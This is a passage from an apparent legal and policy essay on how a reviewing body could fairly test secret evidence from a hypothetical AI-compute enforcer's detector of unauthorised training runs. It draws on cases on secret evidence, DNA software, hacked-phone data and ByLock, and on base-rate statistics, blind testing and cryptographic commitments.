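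The enforcer could object that the dated allegation lets the firm put forward its climate model, which is a kind of alibi. But a judge can see how an ordinary alibi conflicts with the accusation, because a man who was in London on the day in question wasn't at the camp. Here the enforcer would tell the judge in the closed hearing that the dips rule out the climate model, and the firm couldn't correct this reply because it would never hear it.

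Ullah's case supports the firm on this point, because it shows that a detailed allegation can still fall short when the details are not what the accused disputes. The American allegations about al-Dakhil gave dates, a rank and a region of command, but they were little use to Ullah, whose defence was that he was someone else. To answer effectively, he presumably needed to know something about why officials had connected him with al-Dakhil. Jay doesn't reveal in the open judgment whether the further disclosure covered this, and says that Ullah had no right to the underlying evidence or its sources.

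The reviewing body should therefore ask what the firm's defence is before deciding what the gist must include. If a firm says its chips were switched off, the allegation and its date should be enough. For the firm that was running a climate model, the body should normally disclose at least that the evidence came from power readings. If the enforcer wants to withhold even that, it should have to explain why disclosure would do serious harm.

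Asking for the defence first is risky because a guilty firm might claim that the detector was wrong just to learn how it works. If the reviewing body collected the simulation's output and the original logs first, a violator would have to fake them without knowing what the fakes needed to match.

Even then, telling the firm the type of evidence may not be enough. The climate model might produce the dips only with the settings the firm used in March, or the site's power supply might have changed since. An innocent firm could therefore run its test, find nothing unusual and still need the pattern itself to clear its name. If the reviewing body orders the enforcer to disclose the pattern, the enforcer must either do so and risk exposing its detection method or drop the case.

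## When no fair summary is possible

American prosecutors have faced this choice since 1957, when the US Supreme Court ruled in two cases about informants.

### Roviaro and Jencks

In *Roviaro v. United States*, prosecutors accused Albert Roviaro of selling heroin to a man they called John Doe, who was secretly working for the government. They refused to tell Roviaro who Doe was. Doe might have been a useful witness for the defence, because he was the buyer and had told the police that he had never seen Roviaro before. The court overturned the conviction. It told judges to weigh the public's interest in protecting informants against the accused's need to prepare a defence. If the defence needs the secret and prosecutors won't disclose it, the judge may dismiss the case.

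*Jencks v. United States* went further. A jury had convicted Clinton Jencks, a union official in New Mexico, of falsely swearing that he was not a Communist. Two paid FBI informants had testified against him, and he wanted to compare their testimony with the reports they had made to the FBI at the time. The court held that Jencks himself was entitled to see the reports, and that it was not enough for a judge to read them in private and pass on whatever looked useful. If the government preferred to keep them secret, it had to drop the prosecution. Congress softened this rule within months, and if the government now refuses to hand over a witness's reports, the judge usually just strikes that witness's testimony.

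The court insisted in *Jencks* that the government, not the judge, must decide whether a secret is worth more than a conviction. This gives officials a reason to be honest about how much a secret matters, because they must give up the case or part of it to keep the secret, and will presumably do so only when the secret is worth more. Under SIAC's rules, officials who convince the judge that a document is sensitive can keep it secret and still use it, so they lose nothing by exaggerating.

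### The test for a substitute

The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 set out a step-by-step procedure for making this choice in criminal trials. Congress was worried about "graymail", in which a defendant who knows official secrets threatens to reveal them at trial unless prosecutors drop the charges. Under the Act, the judge decides before the trial which secrets the defence needs.

Prosecutors can then offer to replace a secret document with either a summary of it or a statement admitting the facts it would tend to prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the document would. If no substitute meets that standard and the attorney general still objects to disclosure, the judge must dismiss the charges unless a milder step would serve justice better, such as dismissing a single charge, excluding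 a witness, or deciding the disputed point against the government.

The Act also lets prosecutors ask to withhold classified material from the files they hand to the defence before trial. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in a 2025 opinion, they can make this request in a filing that only the judge sees. A judge who has heard only one side may therefore miss material that would have helped the defence.

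This test is stricter than the one in *AF (No 3)*, which requires a gist detailed enough for the accused to instruct a lawyer. The American substitute must leave the accused about as able to defend themselves as they would be with the secret itself.

In the data-centre case, the enforcer could give the firm a good substitute for some secrets. If a secret test showed that the detector had mistaken a climate model for AI training, the enforcer could admit the mistake without disclosing the test, and the firm could use the admission almost as well as the document. But no substitute would work for the ripple, because any summary precise enough to clear the firm would also show violators what to hide.

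### Britain's version

British courts can force a similar choice in civil cases. If the court refuses to keep a document closed and the government still won't disclose it, section 8 of the Justice and Security Act 2013 gives the court much the same powers as SIAC to exclude the document or order concessions.

After *AF (No 3)*, ministers revoked the control orders on AF, AE and AN rather than give them the information that the ruling required. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that the orders should be quashed from the dates they were made, which made claims for damages possible.

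For years, ministers had told the courts that these men were dangerous enough to need severe restrictions. Protecting the secrets may have mattered even more than restricting the men, or the men may have been less dangerous than ministers had claimed. Outsiders can't tell which, because the evidence is still closed.

### The Michaud case

*United States v. Michaud* was a dispute about a detection method. In February 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a website for sharing images of child sexual abuse, and kept it running for about two weeks. Its users were hard to identify because they connected through Tor, a network that hides internet addresses. The FBI sent their computers malware that revealed their real addresses, and one of these led to Jay Michaud in Washington State. Prosecutors charged him with possessing images of child sexual abuse.

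The government gave his lawyers part of the malware but withheld the exploit, the code that used a flaw in the browser to get in. It argued that the exploit showed only how the FBI had entered the computer, not what it did there. The defence wanted to check whether the malware had done more than the FBI admitted, or had left the computer open to someone else who could have planted the images.

The judge, Robert Bryan, accepted that the government had good reason to keep the exploit secret and that Michaud needed it for his defence. He therefore excluded the evidence the malware had produced. The government appealed, then asked in March 2017 to drop the charges because disclosure was "not currently an option". It also asked to keep the right to charge Michaud again if it could ever reveal the code.

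Prosecutors dropped this case, which let them keep using the method's results in others. The Playpen operation led to hundreds of arrests, and most judges who received similar requests for the exploit denied them.

The disclose-or-withdraw rule has a weakness when one method produces many cases. An AI enforcer with thousands of cases could drop the few in which a judge ordered disclosure with little loss, and nobody outside would ever examine its detector. The reviewing body could keep a public count of these withdrawals and reopen other cases that depend on the same disputed feature of the detector, so that each refusal to disclose would put more than one case at risk.

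### Hiding how a case began

An enforcer can avoid the choice through *parallel construction*, which means finding a second source of evidence and letting the court believe that the case started there. In 2013 Reuters reported on a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration that passed on tips from wiretaps, informants and intelligence intercepts. Agents had written instructions to leave the unit out of their reports, their testimony and even their conversations with prosecutors. A former agent said he would hear only that a certain vehicle would be at a certain truck stop, and that the state police would then find an excuse to stop it and bring a dog to search for drugs.

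Officials told Reuters that the practice was legal and protected their sources. Drugs found in a car are real no matter why the police searched it. But a defendant who doesn't know about the original surveillance can't ask a judge whether it was lawful. Human Rights Watch made this objection in *Dark Side* (2018), a report on the secret origins of evidence in American criminal cases. The practice can also hide evidence of innocence, such as an informant's record of lying.

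In the data-centre case, the enforcer could notice the ripple and ask the local fire service to make a "routine" visit, where an inspector photographs the training logs on a screen. If the logs are genuine, an innocent firm has little to fear, because the inspector would have found a climate model instead. This protects the firm far better than penalising it on the ripple alone would.

But the method would conceal how often the detector is wrong. If the detector flagged 100 sites and inspectors found training at 40, the reviewing body would see 40 strong cases and never hear about the other 60. The enforcer would also be deceiving the reviewing body about where its cases came from, unless it admitted that a secret tip led to each inspection. It could admit this without describing the tip.

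### A court that can proceed without a summary

The other way to avoid the choice is to let a court rely on evidence that the accused cannot see, even in summary. The United States did this with the Alien Terrorist Removal Court, which can deport foreigners as terrorists on the basis of classified evidence. The court has five federal judges, and the government has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities.

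Under the United States Code's *Alien Terrorist Removal Procedures* (2011), the government gives the judge the classified evidence and an unclassified summary of it. She must approve the summary if it is "sufficient to enable the alien to prepare a defense". If she rejects it, the government has 15 days to revise it. If she also rejects the revised version, the hearing normally ends.

The law Congress passed in April 1996 required the government to provide a fair summary or drop the case, with no exceptions. Five months later Congress added one. The hearing now continues without a summary if the judge finds that the person's continued presence in the country and giving them the summary would each be likely to cause death, serious injury or "serious and irreparable harm" to national security. The person then receives only a statement that no summary is possible.

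The same amendment gave some help to permanent residents. If the hearing goes ahead without a summary, the judge must appoint a security-cleared "special attorney" to challenge the secret evidence. An attorney who reveals any of it to the resident can face 10 to 25 years in prison. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (2026), an appeal court can also review the facts afresh in such a case. Other foreigners get no special attorney. Vladeck, in *239. The Alien Terrorist Removal Court*, thinks the hardest cases would involve people with strong ties to the country who aren't permanent residents.

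The exception is partly circular. The judge has to decide whether letting someone stay would be dangerous, but the only reason to think so may be an accusation of terrorism that the person has not yet had a fair chance to answer. A more serious secret allegation makes it easier to justify telling the person nothing about it.

### The case of Nazira Haji Zada

The government brought no case before the court for 30 years. Jeff Breinholt, a former Justice Department lawyer who once looked for a test case, told CBS News that the FBI wanted to prosecute its suspects and wouldn't share its files (*DOJ tests limits of secretive, never-before-used court to deport suspected terrorist*). Niles suggested in *Assessing the Constitutionality of the Alien Terrorist Removal Court* that attorneys general may have feared a ruling that the court was unconstitutional.

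On 15 July 2026 the Justice Department filed its first application, against Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old Afghan who had lived in the United States as a permanent resident since 2018. Her son and son-in-law had pleaded guilty to crimes connected with an Islamic State-inspired plan for a mass shooting on Election Day in 2024. The government alleged that Haji Zada had pledged loyalty to the group, helped to indoctrinate her children and supported the plot. She had never faced a criminal charge. FBI agents arrested her at her home in Fort Worth, Texas, on 28 July.

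The chief judge, Joan Ericksen, held the first public hearing two days later. Beck (2026), in *Dispatch*, writes that she had to ask the government's lawyer, Hayden O'Byrne, three times to explain the allegations. He eventually read out the unclassified summary. According to CBS News' *Afghan woman plans to fight DOJ efforts to deport her*, the summary was little more than two paragraphs long, and Matthew Farley, one of Haji Zada's court-appointed lawyers, said some of it only repeated public records from her son's case.

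Farley said the procedure was a way to avoid a criminal trial, with a lower standard of proof. O'Byrne replied that the government was not relying entirely on classified information, and offered the defence 177 pages of documents. CBS News' *Afghan woman in Texas dubbed an "alien terrorist" is deported* reports that the government later said it had shared half a terabyte of data. Neither figure shows whether the defence received the documents that mattered.

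The main dispute was over the lawyers' access to the classified evidence. At least one of them had a security clearance, but the government refused to show them the evidence unless the court ordered it to. In a motion quoted by Law & Crime's *'Pillars of due process'* (2026), the lawyers said they would have to argue for her release "completely blind", which would violate both the statute and the Constitution.

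O'Byrne pointed to the exception for hearings without a summary, probably to argue that residents are entitled to a special attorney only when that exception applies. The wording gives this reading some support, but it would oddly provide a lawyer who had seen the secret evidence to a resident who received no summary and not to a resident who received two vague paragraphs.

Ericksen did not rule on this, but she told the government that she would start by assuming the defence lawyers could see the evidence. On 10 August she ordered it to list every unclassified fact it was using to justify the detention. She also told it to explain why showing each piece of classified evidence to the defence lawyers would be dangerous, according to NOTUS's *A Judge Demanded More Info From the U.S*.

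One of the open allegations was specific enough for a defence to challenge. The government said that Haji Zada had signed a contract to sell the family's house, but NOTUS found property records showing that the family still owned it. Defence lawyers in the earlier criminal case had argued that the claim came from online messages by her son-in-law, who later told the FBI that the messages were false. This gives a judge something to investigate, though it doesn't disprove the allegation, because a person can sign a contract and not complete the sale. Outsiders could not check the classified evidence in this way.

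In the Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Order to Confer* (2026), dated 17 August, Ericksen set a hearing on Haji Zada's release for 27 August and said she would hear the constitutional challenges separately, once both sides had prepared their arguments. Neither hearing took place. On 20 August Haji Zada conceded that she was an "alien terrorist" and gave up her right to appeal, and Ericksen ordered her removal the same day. The removal order stayed sealed until Haji Zada had arrived in Afghanistan, and the Justice Department announced it on 11 September, according to KERA News' *Fort Worth woman deported after accused ties to Islamic State* (2026).

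Todd Blanche, the attorney general, called the outcome a win for national security and the rule of law. Her lawyers said that her decision did not endorse the court's legitimacy, and predicted that the first judge asked to rule on the court would strike it down. They had some reason for hope, because in 1989 the federal appeals court that would have heard the case compared a permanent resident facing secret evidence to Joseph K in Kafka's *The Trial*.

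We can infer little about the strength of the secret evidence from the concession. Haji Zada may have conceded because the allegations were true. But she was also in a jail that allowed her no visits, facing evidence that her lawyers couldn't read, and the government agreed not to use her admission in criminal proceedings, as WYSO's *Alien Terrorist Removal Court deports legal US resident to Afghanistan* reports. Returning to Afghanistan was also dangerous. Human Rights Watch had warned that the country's Taliban rulers regard the Islamic State as an enemy.

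### Who pays when the enforcer can't explain

In the data-centre case, the reviewing body would have to choose between two kinds of harm. If it makes the enforcer drop the training charge and the firm is guilty, people everywhere bear the risk, few of whom are in the courtroom. If it lets the enforcer win on the ripple alone and the firm is innocent, the owners, the employees and the laboratories that needed the climate model bear the whole loss.

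The exception that Congress added in 1996 would give an AI enforcer almost everything it wanted, because both required findings would become routine. Under the draft agreement described by Scher and colleagues, any unauthorised training run above the limit counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the accusation alone would be enough to find that leaving the firm with its chips was dangerous. The enforcer could also argue in every case that describing the ripple would help the next violator.

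Comparing the two harms doesn't protect the firm much either. Suppose letting a violator go free does, on average, 999 times as much harm as closing an innocent firm. Closing a firm then does less expected harm than leaving it open whenever its chance of being guilty is above one in 1,000. If the detector flags one violator and 20 innocent firms, each has about a 5% chance of being guilty, so the enforcer would close all 21.

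That might even be right if the danger is real. But the 20 innocent firms would suffer losses for everyone else's safety, so the states that benefit should compensate them. A firm can recover from a closure if it gets enough money soon enough, whereas nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Compensation would also give the enforcer's backers a reason to want a more accurate detector. Guilty firms would sometimes get the money too, because nobody would have proved the charge against them in a fair hearing.

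Making the enforcer withdraw cases does less harm if the aim is to deter ordinary violators. In the earlier example, the enforcer caught 30% of violators, and deterrence failed only if the risk of a penalty fell below 10%. If the enforcer drops a share *w* of its good cases to protect its method, and a violator loses nothing when a case is dropped, the risk of a penalty is 0.30 × (1 − *w*). This stays above 10% as long as the enforcer drops fewer than two thirds of those cases. Violators would try to increase that share by claiming in every appeal that the detector was wrong, so the reviewing body should first make them produce logs and other records to support the claim.

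The enforcer may also be able to prove a lesser charge openly, in this case that the firm had undeclared chips. The reviewing body could drop the training charge and still order the firm to move the chips to a monitored facility. An innocent firm could keep running its climate model there, and a guilty one would find it much harder to start another banned run.

This would not deal with a model a guilty firm had already trained. The firm could copy the finished model onto a few disks and take it out of the building before the chips moved. If the enforcer thought the model was dangerous, the reviewing body could order a search and freeze the firm's computers for a few days based on the closed evidence. To keep the restrictions longer, the enforcer would have to find evidence it was willing to disclose.

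## Testing a detector that the accused may not examine

Sometimes the enforcer's only evidence will be that a secret detector flagged the firm, and the firm can only answer that the detector made a mistake. The reviewing body then needs to know how likely a flagged site is to be guilty, which depends on both how accurate the detector is and how many innocent sites the enforcer watches.

### Why most flagged sites may be innocent

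Suppose the enforcer monitors 100,000 data centres, 20 of which are running banned training. Its detector flags 95% of violators (its *sensitivity*) and 0.1% of innocent sites (its *false positive rate*). It would therefore flag 19 violators and about 100 innocent sites, so a flagged site would have about a 16% chance of being guilty.

The enforcer could truthfully tell a judge that its detector clears 99.9% of innocent sites, and the judge might conclude that a flagged firm is 99.9% certain to be guilty. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. It overlooks the *base rate*, the share of all sites that are guilty, which here is one in 5,000. With a base rate *b*, a sensitivity *s* and a false positive rate *q*, the chance that a flagged site is guilty is

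*sb* / (*sb* + *q*(1 − *b*)).

The flag still raises the chance of guilt from 0.02% to 16%, which is a good reason to inspect a site but not to close it.

The false positive rate matters far more here than the sensitivity. A detector that caught all 20 violators would raise the chance of guilt only to 17%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave only 10 false alarms and raise the chance of guilt to 66%. If the true rate were 1%, there would be 1,000 false alarms and the chance of guilt would be under 2%.

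How the enforcer chose the site also matters. If it had tested only 200 sites that it already had good reason to suspect, including the same 20 violators, it would expect less than one false alarm, and a flagged site would have about a 99% chance of being a violator. A flag from the same detector can therefore be strong or weak evidence, and a judge can't tell which without knowing how the enforcer chose the site.

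### What the defence needs to know

To make this argument, the firm needs the false positive rate, the number of sites the enforcer screened and the number it flagged. It also needs the test conditions, such as which kinds of computing the developers tried the detector on, because a rate measured on web servers is a poor guide to the rate on climate models. Finally, it needs to know whether any independent evidence supports the flag.

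Suppose a second test catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. Applied to the 119 flagged sites, it would flag about 17 violators and five innocent sites, so about 77% of the sites that failed both tests would be guilty. These figures hold only if the two tests make different mistakes. A satellite image of waste heat would add almost nothing, because chips get hot whether they are running a climate model or training an AI.

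The firm can do without much of what the enforcer most wants to hide, including the sensors' locations and usually the detector's code. It also does not need a list of the training runs the detector missed, which is what a violator would most want to see.

A list of known false alarms is harder to handle. The firm needs to know if its climate model is on the list, but violators who learned that it was could run the model and look for what it has in common with training. The firm could instead give its special advocate a list of every program it ran, and she could compare it with the enforcer's list in the closed hearing without having to ask the firm anything.

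### Messages from hacked phones

European courts have already had to deal with evidence from a secret method in thousands of cases. EncroChat sold encrypted phones, many of them to criminals. In 2020 French police, with Dutch help, used a fake software update to install spyware on the phones. They obtained 115 million messages from about 60,000 users, according to Computer Weekly's *Court finds EncroChat hacked messages admissible as former footballer is jailed*. France shared the messages with other countries but refused to explain its method, which it said was a military secret. A defendant could read the messages police attributed to him, but his experts could not check whether the spyware had copied them correctly.

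A Berlin court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether German prosecutors had obtained the EncroChat messages lawfully. In April 2024, the Court of Justice held that prosecutors may request such data even if nobody can verify its integrity because the technology is confidential, as Eurojust's *Case-law by the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2025) explains. But the later trial must be fair, and in the press release *EncroChat* (2024), the court said that judges must disregard evidence if the accused cannot comment on it and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact.

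This rule could defeat the AI enforcer's case. The flag is the only evidence of training, so it would certainly have a preponderant influence. But *ECJ Ruled in EncroChat Case*, in the legal journal eucrim, notes that the ruling leaves open how much the defence must see before it can comment effectively.

National courts have since ruled differently from one another. In January 2026 a court in València acquitted everyone accused of smuggling a load of cocaine. The only evidence linking them to it was messages from Sky ECC, another phone network that police had hacked, and the defence had asked for the raw data but never received it. Computer Weekly's *Spanish court acquits suspects denied access to ‘raw’ Sky ECC intercepts* called the ruling the most significant rejection yet of such evidence.

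In the same case, customs officers had seized about 117 kg of cocaine, but the messages described a shipment more than ten times as large, according to VICE's *Sky ECC*. Smugglers might have removed the rest, or the police might have had only part of the conversation. The defence couldn't check either explanation because it did not have the full chat histories.

Computer Weekly's *Police intercept evidence from Sky ECC cryptophone network ‘unreliable’* describes an Antwerp trial in which Duncan Campbell, an expert for the defence, compared two sets of Sky ECC data that prosecutors had described as identical and found 108,000 extra messages in the newer one. The court said it would consider his findings but refused to postpone the trial for further analysis. Campbell had found the discrepancy without seeing the raw data or the hacking method. An expert could similarly have the AI enforcer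 run its detector twice on the same power readings and check that the results match.

In Manchester, a month before the EU ruling, Judge Nicholas Dean admitted EncroChat messages against three men, who then pleaded guilty. He wrote that this was "not a case of flawed or corrupted software" that made people look like criminals. That conclusion is easier to accept for messages than for a detector's output, because police can compare messages with a suspect's movements or with drugs they have seized, and some users sent pictures of themselves. A dip in a power reading has no content to check in this way.

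Courts have also rejected this evidence for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The Berlin court that had asked for the EU ruling excluded the messages in December 2024 because prosecutors had not obtained a German judge's approval, according to Computer Weekly's *German court finds hacked EncroChat phone evidence inadmissible*.

### The ByLock list

The hacked-phone cases mostly concern whether the data are accurate. In *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found the trial unfair even though it accepted that the data about the accused were accurate.

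Turkey blamed the movement led by the cleric Fethullah Gülen for the attempted coup of July 2016, and prosecuted thousands of people for using ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The Turkish intelligence service had copied data from the app's server in Lithuania and concluded that only members of the movement used the app. Courts then treated using ByLock as almost automatic proof of belonging to a terrorist organisation.

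Officials identified users partly from internet records of which phones had connected to the server. In December 2017 they removed 11,480 people from their list because another app had sent their phones to the server without their knowledge. The list had contained about 130,000 names a few months earlier, so roughly one in eleven may have been wrong. Some of those removed were in custody, and DW reported that Ankara's chief prosecutor would seek the release of nearly 1,000 of them unless there was other evidence against them. One hidden cause had produced thousands of false alarms, and one popular climate model might do the same.

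Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, denied using ByLock. Turkish judges gave him the reports about his account but not the raw data from the server. The Strasbourg court was satisfied that he had used the app, because his account details on the server matched separate connection records from phone companies. It also accepted that there may have been good reasons to withhold the raw data, which contained information about many other suspects.

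But the Turkish courts had never told him why they withheld the data, and they ignored his request for an independent examination. They also didn't answer his argument that ByLock had been available in public app stores for about two years, which made it doubtful that only members used it. The Strasbourg court held that when the defence can't test evidence directly, judges must subject it to "the most searching scrutiny".

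The police reported what was in his account only after his conviction had become final. He had sent one message, which gave his name, and received one, which said "Hello teacher". The account also contained emails, some of which praised the Gülen movement, but he could have cited the two messages to argue that he had hardly used the app.

In the data-centre case, too, the dispute is about what the dips in the power draw mean. A second power meter could confirm the dips, as the phone records confirmed the connection, but it could not show that the chips were training an AI. The reviewing body should therefore ask whether the enforcer's other evidence supports the inference that the firm disputes.

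Mistakes of this kind also recur across many cases. The Strasbourg court had about 8,500 similar applications pending when it ruled. It later found that Turkey had violated another 239 people's right to a fair trial, according to Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025). If a global enforcer adopted a wrong inference, it could create similar backlogs around the world at once.

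### DNA software

American courts have had to decide whether the accused may examine a program's *source code*, the instructions its programmers wrote. One such program, TrueAllele, calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. Its maker keeps the code secret for commercial reasons.

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes two appeal courts that reached opposite conclusions about whether the defence may examine the code. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court refused access because published descriptions of the method and studies of its accuracy seemed to be enough. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered prosecutors to let the defence examine the code under a protective order restricting what the defence could do with it.

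The defence in *Pickett* had a persuasive example in FST, a similar program that New York City's DNA laboratory had used. A federal judge ordered the disclosure of its code in 2016, and experts then found that it left out some of the less informative DNA data. No published description mentioned this omission, which could make a suspect look guiltier. Coding errors in another such program, STRmix, had affected 60 cases in Australia.

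The New Jersey judges also noticed that Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele and had a financial interest in it, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies of its accuracy that prosecutors relied on.

A judge may want evidence of a flaw before ordering disclosure of a program's code, but the flaw may be visible only in the code. Cen and colleagues counted 24 proceedings in which defendants sought TrueAllele's code, and courts refused in 21. The defence in *Pickett* succeeded partly because a different judge had already allowed a comparable program's code to be examined. An appellant against a global AI enforcer would probably have no such program to cite. The reviewing body should therefore have independent experts audit the detector before the enforcer uses it.

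A protective order would also suit the enforcer less well than TrueAllele's maker, which could sue for its losses if an expert leaked its DNA-analysis code. If the enforcer's detection method leaked, damages would not make the detector work again. The auditors should therefore work for the reviewing body, and appellants should be able to question them.

### Secret risk scores

SyRI, a Dutch government system, combined records about people's work, benefits, taxes and housing to flag those at greater risk of committing fraud. The government refused to reveal how SyRI worked, even to the court that was judging it. Like the AI enforcer, the government argued that people would change their behaviour if they knew what the system looked for.

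In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges could not tell whether the risk model was accurate, because the government had given them nothing they could verify. The law provided too few safeguards to make up for this. A person with a high risk score would not necessarily be told about it, so few people could have challenged a mistake.

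The Dutch government therefore lost the whole system through secrecy, while prosecutors in a case like *Michaud* lost only one case. An AI enforcer that shows its detector to nobody would also risk losing its whole system. It could reduce this risk by showing the detector to the judge in a closed hearing, which the EU's Court of Justice later required of companies with trade secrets.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The Court of Justice held that the credit agency had to explain to her, in terms she could understand, how it had used her data to reach that result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The agency might be able to satisfy the rule by telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

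If the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the secret against the customer's right to know. A national law can't put trade secrecy first in every case. The judge therefore has more freedom than SIAC has.

The reviewing body could copy this weighing, but it should not copy the kind of explanation the court suggested. A customer who learns that paying off a debt would improve her score may pay it off, which makes her a better credit risk. But if the enforcer told the firm that it would not have flagged a site with irregular pauses, violators would make their pauses irregular and keep training.

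### Veerpalu and the limit nobody had proved

A detector also needs a *decision limit*, the score above which it treats a case as a violation. Even if the measurement is sound, a limit set too low will produce false alarms.

Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier and double Olympic champion, tested positive for growth hormone in 2011, and the International Ski Federation banned him for three years. The body produces several forms of the hormone, while the injected drug contains only one. The test measures the ratio between these forms in the blood, and a ratio above the limit counts as doping.

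Veerpalu appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which overturned the ban in March 2013. The arbitrators accepted that the test itself was reliable and said that many factors suggested he had used the hormone. But they found that the federation had not proved that the limit was right. They were dissatisfied with the small number of samples behind it, the unexplained removal of some data, and the evidence for the statistical curve the researchers had used.

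The limit was supposed to produce no more than one false positive in 10,000 clean samples. By a common rule of thumb, if *n* clean samples give no false positives, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Confirming that rate directly would therefore take about 30,000 clean samples, none of them testing positive. The researchers had far fewer, so they had to use a curve to estimate how often extreme ratios occur naturally.

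An AI enforcer could let appellants check how many innocent sites its detector would flag without revealing what the detector measures. Suppose the detector scores how regular the dips in a site's power consumption are, and flags any site that scores above 0.8. The enforcer could publish the scores of several thousand innocent sites as a plain list of numbers. A statistician for the firm could check how many are above 0.8 and whether the enforcer left any out, without knowing that the scores relate to power. But the enforcer shouldn't tell a firm its own score, because a violator could then change one thing at a time and see whether the score falls.

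### Blind testing

An independent laboratory could measure the detector's error rates without seeing the detector. It would run training of the banned kind at some test sites, on a small and authorised scale, and permitted programs such as climate models at the others. The enforcer would report which sites its detector flagged, without knowing which were running the banned kind of training. The laboratory would then calculate the sensitivity and the false positive rate, and publish only those two figures.

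The test needs real training runs as well as innocent programs. Otherwise the enforcer could get a perfect result by flagging nothing. The test sites must also look ordinary, because an enforcer that recognises one could treat it more carefully than a real site.

By the same rule of thumb, the laboratory would need 3,000 innocent runs with no false alarms to be confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1%. It couldn't afford to run each one for five weeks on 1,000 chips, so it would have to use shorter runs or fewer chips. The detector might behave differently on those runs than on full-sized sites.

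Blind testing would still be much better than studies by the enforcer's own developers. But it measures average accuracy, and a detector can be accurate on average while performing very badly on one kind of site.

Suppose that 200 of the 100,000 sites run the firm's climate model, and that the detector wrongly flags 40% of the innocent ones. These climate sites account for 80 of the 100 false alarms, and the other 20 are spread over the remaining sites. The overall false positive rate is still 0.1%, so the detector would pass a blind test that measured only the average. But if violators are no more common among the climate sites than elsewhere, a flagged climate site has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being guilty, compared with nearly 1 in 2 for any other flagged site.

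The reviewing body could therefore ask for a separate error rate for each common type of program. This would multiply the number of test runs needed, since showing that the rate is below 0.1% for a single type takes 3,000 runs of that type. These rates would also not cover programs that only one firm uses.

### Testing the firm's own program

A better way to examine a particular flag is to test the detector on the appellant's own program. The firm would hand over its climate model with the settings it used in March. The laboratory would run it 30 times on similar chips, mixed in with 30 training runs, and the enforcer would have to identify the training runs.

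Cen and colleagues argue more generally that one form of access can often replace another, so supervised testing may sometimes substitute for reading the source code. Here it would test the firm's defence directly without revealing to the firm what the detector measures. The secrecy also makes the test more trustworthy, because a guilty firm can't easily write a climate model that produces the dips if it doesn't know the detector looks for them.

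If the detector flagged 12 of the 30 climate runs, the flag in the firm's case would be nearly worthless as evidence of training. The firm would still need its logs to show that it was running the climate model in March. If the detector flagged none, the rule of thumb would show only that its false positive rate for this program is probably below 10%, which is 100 times the rate the enforcer claims. Confirming the claimed rate would take nearly 3,000 more runs, and even then the site's own power supply might have misled the detector in the firm's case.

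A violator could also appeal just to find out which programs set the detector off. The reviewing body could let each appellant test only the program it claims to have run, and give the detailed result only to the judge and the special advocate.

The enforcer could cheat as well, by correcting the detector's flaws before the test and presenting the new version as the one that flagged the firm. The laboratory would need proof that it was testing the program that flagged the firm, which cryptography can provide without revealing the code.

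## Proving a detection sound without revealing how it was made

The enforcer can publish a *commitment* to its detector before it accuses anyone, and later prove that it hasn't changed the detector. A commitment is a cryptographic seal that fixes a file's contents at a given date without revealing them.

### Sealing the detector

The enforcer makes the seal with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The enforcer adds a long random number to the detector's code, hashes the two together and publishes the result. Later it can give the code and the random number to the laboratory, which repeats the calculation. If the strings match, the code is the same as when the enforcer made the seal.

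The random number prevents a violator from guessing what the enforcer sealed. If the enforcer sealed only the word "power", a violator could hash "power", "heat" and a few other words and see which string matched. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, compare a commitment to a locked box handed to a recipient. The recipient can't see inside, and the sender can no longer change the contents.

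A commitment might have settled one question about FST, the New York DNA program that left out some data. A state commission approved the program before the city's laboratory began using it in criminal cases in 2011. When a defence expert read the code in 2016, he argued that the laboratory must have added the omission after the approval. If the commission had sealed the version it approved, he could have checked whether the code had changed since then.

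Even correcting a spelling mistake in the code breaks the seal. Bamberger and colleagues point out that a regulator has to decide how precisely to define what it has approved. If it seals a program for one particular computer, the laboratory needs new approval whenever it buys another. If it seals only a general description, programmers can make important changes without new approval. If an AI enforcer kept learning from new cases, every update would produce a new detector that needed testing and sealing.

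### Proofs about a hidden file

The firm in the data-centre case can't check the seal the way the laboratory does, because it isn't allowed to see the code. It needs a *zero-knowledge proof*, a protocol that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers introduced the idea in 1985.

Bamberger and colleagues explain zero-knowledge proofs with a story adapted from a book by Ron Aharoni. A man boasts that he can tell at a glance how many needles are on a pine tree. A mathematician doubts him, secretly pulls off a handful, and asks how many she is holding. If he can count the tree at a glance, he can subtract the new total from the old one. She then counts the needles in her hand to check his answer. She never learns how many are on the tree, and the number he gives her is one she could have counted without him.

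If the handful could be any number from 1 to 100, a bluffer would guess right about once in 100 attempts, and three times in a row about once in a million. An honest man always passes, a bluffer almost always fails, and the mathematician learns only that the boast is true. Cryptographers call these properties completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

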